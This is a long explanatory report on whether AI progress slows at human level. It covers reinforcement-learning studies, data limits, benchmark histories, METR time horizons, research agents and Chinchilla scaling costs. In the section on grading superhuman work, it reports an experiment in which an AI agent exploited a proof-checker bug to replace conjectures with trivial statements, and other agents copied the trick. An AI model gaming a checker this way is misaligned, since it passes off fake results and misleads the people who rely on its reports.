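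Models that use tools may be able to find new solutions by themselves. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a search tool and questions that needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Within 64 attempts, the base model could solve 77 of 100 such questions. After reinforcement learning on 200 practice questions, it could solve 81, gaining five and losing one, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison with a copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same practice questions is more convincing. The copy could solve only 73, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy could not, while missing one that the copy solved.

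Researchers also disagree about whether a model can combine skills into new ones. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that a model pretrained only on two separate operations could not do one after the other, and that reinforcement learning didn't help until the pretraining data included some combined examples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of sub-tasks that the model can already solve. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, similarly found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as new forms of solution. Base models are trained on much of the internet, which contains many examples of people combining steps, so the failure in the first experiment may be uncommon in practice.

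These findings conflict less than you would expect from the papers' titles. Training that scores single answers as pass or fail mostly makes a model more reliable. Training can extend what a model can do when it provides something to learn from on the way to a full solution, such as partial credit, a worked example or the result of a search. Nearly all these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers can achieve.

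The sceptical result also doesn't put the limit at human level. If Yue and colleagues are right, training can't take a model beyond what its base model could produce in many attempts, but nobody has shown that this limit matches what a person could produce. A base model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can combine what is in it in ways no author did. A method that reliably got the best of 256 attempts from a base model could make it better than the best humans in some fields without teaching it anything new, and the mathematical results of 2026 make this hard to dismiss.

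### Running out of human text

Genewein and colleagues name several obstacles that might slow AI progress beyond human level, and three of them concern what a machine can learn from. The most familiar is the supply of data. Models are growing faster than the amount of new text worth training on, and Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Pictures and video would extend the supply, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

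The obvious substitute for human text is text that models write themselves. But if developers simply train each model on the previous one's output, quality stops improving and can get worse. Genewein and colleagues propose a method like AlphaGo Zero's, in which a model uses extra computing to produce better answers than it normally would, either by reasoning for longer or by comparing many attempts. Developers then train the next model to give those answers straight away. Simulations and autonomous work would supply more data, in amounts that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much the shortage of human text will matter, but think these sources might grow fast enough to keep it from stopping progress.

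This seems reasonable for mathematics and software, where a program can discard the bad answers. It is less convincing for subjects where the missing information is about the world. Reasoning alone cannot reveal how a new drug affects the liver if nobody has measured the effect. *Limits to Learning* makes the same point about rockets.

People learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. Some collections of training text contain three trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because human brains start with what evolution gave them and also learn from sight, touch and conversation, but it suggests that better methods could extract far more from existing text.

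### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects a deeper problem, called the abstraction barrier. People invented ideas such as force and cause by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them over many generations. Language models receive these ideas ready-made. They may be excellent at recombining them but still unable to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner claims that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only something that experiences the world can connect symbols to it. If he is right, AI might surpass us in speed and memory while remaining confined to human ideas.

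Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity.

That is probably true, but no person alive in 1600 could have done it either. It took about three centuries, many people and a great deal of new measurement. The example would count against machines in particular only if a model failed where people with the same time and instruments succeeded. *Limits to Learning* goes further and describes Einstein's theories as a recombination of ideas already available to him, including Maxwell's equations and Riemann's geometry. If human discovery works that way, a machine that is good at recombining ideas is less handicapped than Lerchner supposes.

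There is also evidence that a machine can form concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess only by playing itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for patterns that guided its choice of plan, and kept those that another network could learn from and that didn't appear in human games. They gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

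Four players is a small sample, and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. But the study is hard to reconcile with the claim that computation can't produce new concepts. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols, with 64 squares, fixed rules and a clear result. AlphaZero never had to work out from camera images that pieces exist. So the study weakens the general claim, but not the narrower one that computation can't find new concepts in messy observations of nature.

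If the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues expect AI could get past it by learning from direct interaction with the world, but it could then test new ideas only as fast as it could run experiments. They also think large groups of AI systems might far exceed human ability even if each system stayed near human level.

### Grading work above human level

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it is hard to score work that is better than any person could produce. If human graders can't tell a brilliant legal strategy from one that merely sounds brilliant, training will reward whatever sounds brilliant. Fixed tests don't solve the problem, because models soon reach the top score.

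Automatic graders can also fail, because training pushes models to find any error in them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial statement. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment believe the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help.

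Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to keep grading useful as models improve. Machines could generate the tests, for example by setting problems for each other or competing directly. A contest produces a winner however good the players are, so AlphaGo Zero never needed a grader who understood its moves. Alternatively, developers could reward open-ended achievements such as scientific progress. These are hard to fake but rare, so the model would get little feedback. AI could help people monitor both kinds of training, but Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem.

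It is often much easier to check an answer than to find one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97. A proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found, as long as the checker has no bugs and the statement is the one people meant to prove. Sometimes people can measure a result even when nobody can judge the work that led to it. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers measured how far opinions moved, so nobody had to decide which arguments were good.

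### Where progress is likely to be fastest

AI will therefore probably move past humans first, and furthest, in work that a machine can check easily and reliably, such as mathematics, programming, games and parts of engineering. Progress should be slower where each result takes months or years, as in drug trials or business strategy, and slowest where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, as in history or moral philosophy. In those fields models will depend more on human examples and judges, so the imitation argument still partly applies.

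How much training in the checkable fields improves performance in the others depends on whether skills transfer. The evidence from small models is mixed. In a second test by Sun and colleagues, on simulating bouncing balls, training carried over to harder versions of familiar problems and to new combinations of them, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution. When Zhai and colleagues trained a model to search for information, its performance in mathematics stayed the same.

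Only some of the work of designing better AI, the field that most affects all others, can be checked quickly. A developer can find out within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but learning whether a new line of research was worth starting may take months of expensive experiments.

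## How fast AI systems have passed human performance

If human ability were a natural stopping point, AI should improve quickly at a task until it came close to the best people, then slow down and stay slow. This can be checked against seventy years of records, which show how long machines took to cross the human range, from a beginner's level to the best human's, and in some cases how fast they improved afterwards.

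### Games, photographs and eye scans

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of a series of studies that date when AI reached the bottom and the top of the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | Beats novices, about 1956 | Draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
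| Chess | Elo rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above the best human's, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beats somebody who has just learned it, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Classifying photographs | Fewer errors than untrained volunteers, 2012 | Fewer errors than a trained person, 2015 | 3 |
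| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | about 20 |

Chess offers the clearest test, because ratings cover machines on both sides of the human level. The best machine's rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. By July 2020 it had reached 3,558, a rise of about 47 points a year. Machines improved about as fast above the best human's level as below it. The early figures are uncertain, since the rating of 800 comes from an unsourced graph, but a ceiling near the human level would have slowed progress sharply after 2006, and no such slowdown occurred. AI Impacts also suspects that machines helped raise the human record to 2,882, because top players can learn from them.

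The dates for Go are less certain. Early programs did not play in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses about when they passed beginners. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 doesn't prove it was the better player overall. But if that version could beat Ke in more than 11 of 100 games, then AlphaGo Zero, which beat it in 89 of 100 games that October, would have been stronger than Ke.

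Draughts programs stopped improving soon after they caught up with people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts AI's arrival at the top of the human range in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Schaeffer's 2007 proof then showed that no program can beat a perfect opponent. The ceiling argument predicts this pattern, but Tinsley was already close to perfect, and people come that close in few other tasks.

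The StarCraft figure overstates what DeepMind's AlphaStar had achieved. According to Korzekwa (2020), the professional it beat had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win shows that AlphaStar played at a high professional level, but not that it was better than the best human. How well AlphaStar compares with humans also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person physically can.

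Image recognition provides the strongest evidence that AI progress slows at human level. In the ImageNet contest, a program made five guesses at each photograph's category and was marked correct if any guess matched the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the low end of human performance at a 19% error rate, the median of five people who tried the test. It puts the high end at 5.1%, the score of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories. The winning program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. Programs reached 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, then improved more slowly. srconstantin's blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) observed that gains in image recognition seemed to be flattening as programs approached or passed human accuracy.

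The test would have produced this pattern whether or not there was a human ceiling. A program that has a 4.5% error rate can improve by at most 4.5 percentage points. Some of the labels are also wrong, so a program can name the object correctly and still be marked wrong. Nobody knows what a gifted human would score after years of practice, because people don't spend years sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

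The record for eye scans shows how easily one could mistake a pause for a ceiling. Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a grader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that a grader clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, takes the average of 14 ophthalmologists as the expert level, which is 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. An algorithm from 1996 managed 88.4% and 83.5%. For the next two decades no program matched the specialists on both measures, and one from 2013 reached 97% sensitivity only by letting specificity fall to 59%. Then in late 2016 a Google system achieved 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with the eight ophthalmologists in the comparison. (Johnson's summary says that the crossing took about ten years, but the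 dates are twenty years apart.)

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, took machines past the level just below a specialist, a level that an observer in 2014 might well have thought they could not pass. The studies used different sets of photographs, so the figures don't form a single trend. Researchers also usually score such programs against the pooled opinion of several specialists, so a program that noticed something all the specialists had missed would lose marks for it.

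*AI Performance on Human Tasks* examines how long machines took to get from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman. But it reports that developers tested some programs only against experts, so it is impossible to tell when those programs passed an ordinary person.

### Recent tests

Scores on newer tests have risen from far below human level to near or above it in little more than a year. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified an AI score of 92.5%, well above the human average. But people have solved these puzzles too, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could do anything the best human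 cannot.

ARC-AGI-3, the next version, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that leading AI models scored at most 0.5% at the launch in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The lower score used a standard harness that is the same for every developer's models, and the higher one used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long history of moves. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score matters more for judging whether AI can play these games as well as people, since nobody has to use the standard harness. Neither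 score can be compared directly with the 60% on ARC-AGI-2, because that figure is for an average person, while the human 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that every game can be solved by at least some people.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models. Since the launch, Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, corrected the set and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections probably raised scores, because a model can match a wrong answer key only by luck, but they can hardly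 explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe mathematically how tests wear out. In their model, the power of a question to tell leading AI systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when the two are equal. A question that is much too easy reveals nothing because every system gets it right, and one that is much too hard reveals nothing because they all fail. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. A fully leaked question has no power at all, because a system may simply remember the answer.

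Esposito and Zhang want more spending on expert-written questions, and some of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform for expert evaluators, but their point about saturation doesn't depend on that evidence. Models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a language test, less than eighteen months after its release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

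Scores on any one test will flatten near the maximum, even if the ability being tested keeps improving. People usually write questions that people can answer, so the maximum is often near human level, and the flattening can make it look as if AI has stopped improving there. The speed of the rise is also misleading, because designers tend to pick questions that people can answer but current models can't. AI may master a task chosen for being just beyond current models sooner than it would master an ordinary job.

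### Measures that span many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining tests. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 458* that it tracks different models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so Epoch can jointly estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. If a model has saturated the easy tests, its scores on the hard ones determine its position.

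The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

No point on the index marks human ability, but other results give a rough idea of where people would be. Shah and colleagues report that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems, placed among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad, and beat PhD-level experts on GPQA. By the end of 2024, then, the best general model was well inside the human range in several fields and above it on at least one test. The index has risen faster since then. Its units are arbitrary, so this need not mean that usefulness is rising faster, but if progress generally stopped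 near human level, the tests that make up the index should have shown it by now.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
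|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It reports that the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR changed its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

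Anthropic quotes METR's judgement that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, and METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks would help. But the measure uses tasks that people can finish, so it can show AI catching up with people but not how far AI might go beyond them.

A success rate of 50% is also far below what an employer would accept. At 80% the horizon is shorter, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. If it is a quarter as long, a model needs two doublings to do at 80% what it now does at 50%. This would delay the forecast by about six months at the recent rate of one doubling every 89 days, or about thirteen months at the slower long-run rate of one every 196 days. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reports a similar delay.

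Reliability matters more when a job has many parts. If a project needs ten steps in a row and each succeeds 80% of the time, the project succeeds 11% of the time. At 50% a step, it succeeds once in about a thousand attempts. A model that detects its mistakes and retries will do better. But a model can have a time horizon of many hours and still be unable to do a job without supervision.

### New mathematics

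Tests usually require somebody to know the answers in advance, a weakness that unsolved problems avoid. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, including results related to the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

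Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. Anyone can repeat that check, but it proves the intended result only if the formal statement matches it. Human readers have to check the other manuscripts, which OpenAI warns could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published and mathematicians have then had at least two years to examine it, so it can't settle the Navier–Stokes claim before late 2028.

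If that proof holds, it is stronger evidence against a human ceiling in mathematics than any benchmark score, because leading specialists had tried to solve the problem for decades. Most of the other manuscripts are harder to judge. Mathematicians regularly solve open problems, so a new proof of something few people had attempted would show only that a model can work at a professional level.

### Open-ended research

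AI does much worse when no program can check the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that predicts from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the old.

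The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question for six days. It had full web access, extra computing for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. The authors graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

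The agents reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones.

The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, after weak tests on artificial data, and used its remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished drafts, rejected all of them over fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats,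 and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real data set instead of relying on artificial ones, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers make a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent, and two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. But scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline, and the AI reviewers found similar faults.

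The human comparison is less fair than it looks, because the original authors had months and nobody gave other researchers the same six days. A good researcher might also fail to produce a conference paper in that time, but she probably wouldn't stop hours before the deadline with a paper that her own reviewer had just rejected, as one of the agents did. The experiment also left out the strongest models, because Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research and GPT-6 Astra had not yet come out.

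The result shows that these agents fell short of skilled professionals at choosing what to study and knowing when to start over. The agents had not reached human level, so the result doesn't show that AI stops there. Agents have done better in AI research that has a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one on training a small language model as fast as possible.

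### Work inside AI companies

Results from real work fall between those from the tests and those from the rejected papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Agents took on more kinds of work during the year, including monitoring experiments and giving technical help, but did very little high-level planning.

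The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's help in improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger before the process could sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, two of his reasons are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of research and that there is no sign yet of overall progress speeding up. Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew from June to October 2026, but far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's tests had implied. He thinks the tests mislead because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messy. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also describes METR's tasks as well defined and easy to score.

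OpenAI's figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may make agents look more reliable than they are. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and as agents get better, researchers may give them harder work that would take a person just as long. The success rate could then stay level even though the agents had improved.

Noahpinion quotes a METR report which found that AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI's own contribution to the research. The report relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on unpublished data, so outsiders can't check it.

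### Where progress has slowed

Whether AI slows near human level depends on the kind of task. Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best player, and Go programs were still making large gains in the months after AlphaGo beat Ke. Draughts programs stopped improving because they reached the limit of what the game allows. Image classifiers slowed near human accuracy, but they were also close to the maximum score on the test, so the slowdown could reflect a limit of the machines or of the test. On puzzles and mathematics problems with definite answers, models have gone from scoring almost nothing to nearly full marks in about fourteen months, and the harder tests that followed have usually shown that they were still improving.

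In open-ended research, progress looks slower and AI remains below skilled professionals. A ceiling at human level would matter most in this kind of work, but we can't yet tell from the record whether one exists. Slow progress could mean that AI will never reach human level, or only that it will take longer. The eye-scan programs, for example, stayed just below specialists for twenty years, then surpassed them with a better method.

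It would support the ceiling argument if AI matched good researchers at open-ended work and then failed to improve for years, despite better methods and much more compute. Chess and Go come closest to a fair test, because it is clearly possible to play both better than the best human does, and AI kept improving past human level in both.

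## What it costs to train a more capable system

According to the cost argument, AI could surpass the best humans, but no one will pay to make that happen. A high price alone would not stop everyone, since companies and governments already build very expensive things. The argument is much stronger if each gain costs several times as much as the last, because even an enormous budget would then run out after a few gains. Experiments on language models suggest that training costs rise this way, at least while the training method stays the same.

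### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a larger model that the team built to test it. The formula is

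L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the model's average penalty for each token it predicts, so lower is better.
- E is the penalty that a perfect predictor would still pay, because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers choose to fit their results. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the error falls as the model and the data grow.

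The term A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from training it on too little text. Their sum is the reducible error, the only part that a bigger budget can reduce.

Training takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out the adjustments takes twice as many operations again. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use 1% less text. The first error term then shrinks by about a% and the second grows by about b%. The best split is where the two changes cancel, which means that

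a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, and halving the reducible error means halving both. Halving the first takes a model 2^(1/a) times as large, and halving the second takes 2^(1/b) times as much text. Compute has to rise by the product of the two, 2^(1/a + 1/b). More generally, the reducible error falls in proportion to

C^(−ab/(a + b)),

where C is the training compute.

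Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected them to about 0.35 and 0.37. The table shows what each fit implies for halving the reducible error.

| Fit | Model size | Training text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | about 50 times |

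Suppose a training run costs $100 million. On the corrected fit, halving its reducible error would cost about $5 billion, and halving it again about $240 billion. Few organisations could afford the second halving, and none could afford a third. If nothing else changed, the cost argument would be hard to rebut.

### How far to trust the formula

Before 2022, developers followed a scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Under that law, a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so the largest models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

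Besiroglu and colleagues had no access to the original results, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit matched those runs much better than the published fit did. They traced the difference to rounded exponents and to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The precision claimed in the original paper would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponents are uncertain by about 0.02 each. If both were off by that much in the same direction, a halving would take from 40 to 60 times as much compute.

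The practical advice has held up better than the exponents. The corrected fit gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice still applies under various changes to the data and methods. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices about the formula, the training and the fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that predicts larger runs better than Chinchilla's in most tests.

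Developers also no longer focus only on minimising training cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. By the corrected formula, such a model would have a higher error than Chinchilla despite using about a fifth more training compute, but it is nearly nine times smaller and therefore much cheaper to run.

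### Error is not ability

The scaling law forecasts a model's prediction error but not how well the model will write programs or find proofs, which is what people want it to do.

Prediction error is only loosely connected to test performance. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla used about the same training compute as its earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla's prediction error on one collection of web pages was only 3.5% lower, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

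A model can become much more skilled while its average error falls only slightly, because the tokens that require skill are rare. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a better model gives the right token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The penalty on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average penalty falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's total. Learning to recite common copyright notices perfectly might lower the average more without making the model any more useful.

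Long tasks can magnify small gains. If a model's success rate on each of ten steps rises from 80% to 95%, it finishes the whole task 60% of the time instead of 11%. Even if the improvement was gradual, it would look sudden to somebody who measured only finished tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow may look sudden because of this kind of measurement.

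The scaling law is good evidence that lower error becomes expensive, but the cost argument holds only if greater ability does too. Although each halving of the error costs 50 times as much, each useful gain in ability may or may not. Some abilities may need a large fall in error, and others may not depend on text prediction at all.

### What has offset the cost

The law also assumes a fixed method and leaves out the price of computing, and both have changed quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute rises tenfold each year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Hardware has been getting cheaper for six decades, while spending has been rising for about one. Multiplying the hardware and spending factors gives 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

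If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows fiftyfold in about 20 months. Developers have been able to keep training more capable systems, even though the cost rises very steeply with capability, because everything that reduces the cost has also been growing exponentially.

The factor for algorithms is the least certain of the three. The estimate of 3 comes partly from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute later programs needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. Studies of language models found similar or perhaps higher rates. A study that combined many benchmarks estimated the gain for modern models at a factor of about 6 per year, and some estimates are as high as 60.

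These estimates differ largely because they count different things. A study that holds the training text fixed and measures prediction error will miss improvements in the text itself. A study that compares how much compute models needed to reach the same test score will include those improvements, along with whatever the later model learned from stronger models' answers. The period matters too, since a few years of fast progress can make the rate look very high. It is also usually easier to reproduce a result with less compute than to achieve it first. A rate of 60 might therefore be right for developers who are catching up but much too high for those building the most capable model, whose costs are the ones that matter here.

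### How large training runs have become

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times as many as GPT-4.

No comparable public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. If the trend had continued, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a forecast of 2 × 10^28 for a model in 2028. Both numbers are one writer's inferences, and Anthropic has not published a figure. Without published figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the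 progress described in the last section came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

A more capable model doesn't always need a larger final run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release before GPT-5 was about a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a very large model that many users found disappointing. OpenAI had focused more on post-training, the stages that follow text prediction, and Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had learned to expand those stages.

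But GPT-5 wasn't necessarily cheaper to develop. The compute for the final training run doesn't include the experiments that precede it, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The cost of each improvement could therefore rise even if the cost of the final run stayed constant.

### Power, chips and memory

A developer with unlimited money would still have to find enough electricity and chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade.

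| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

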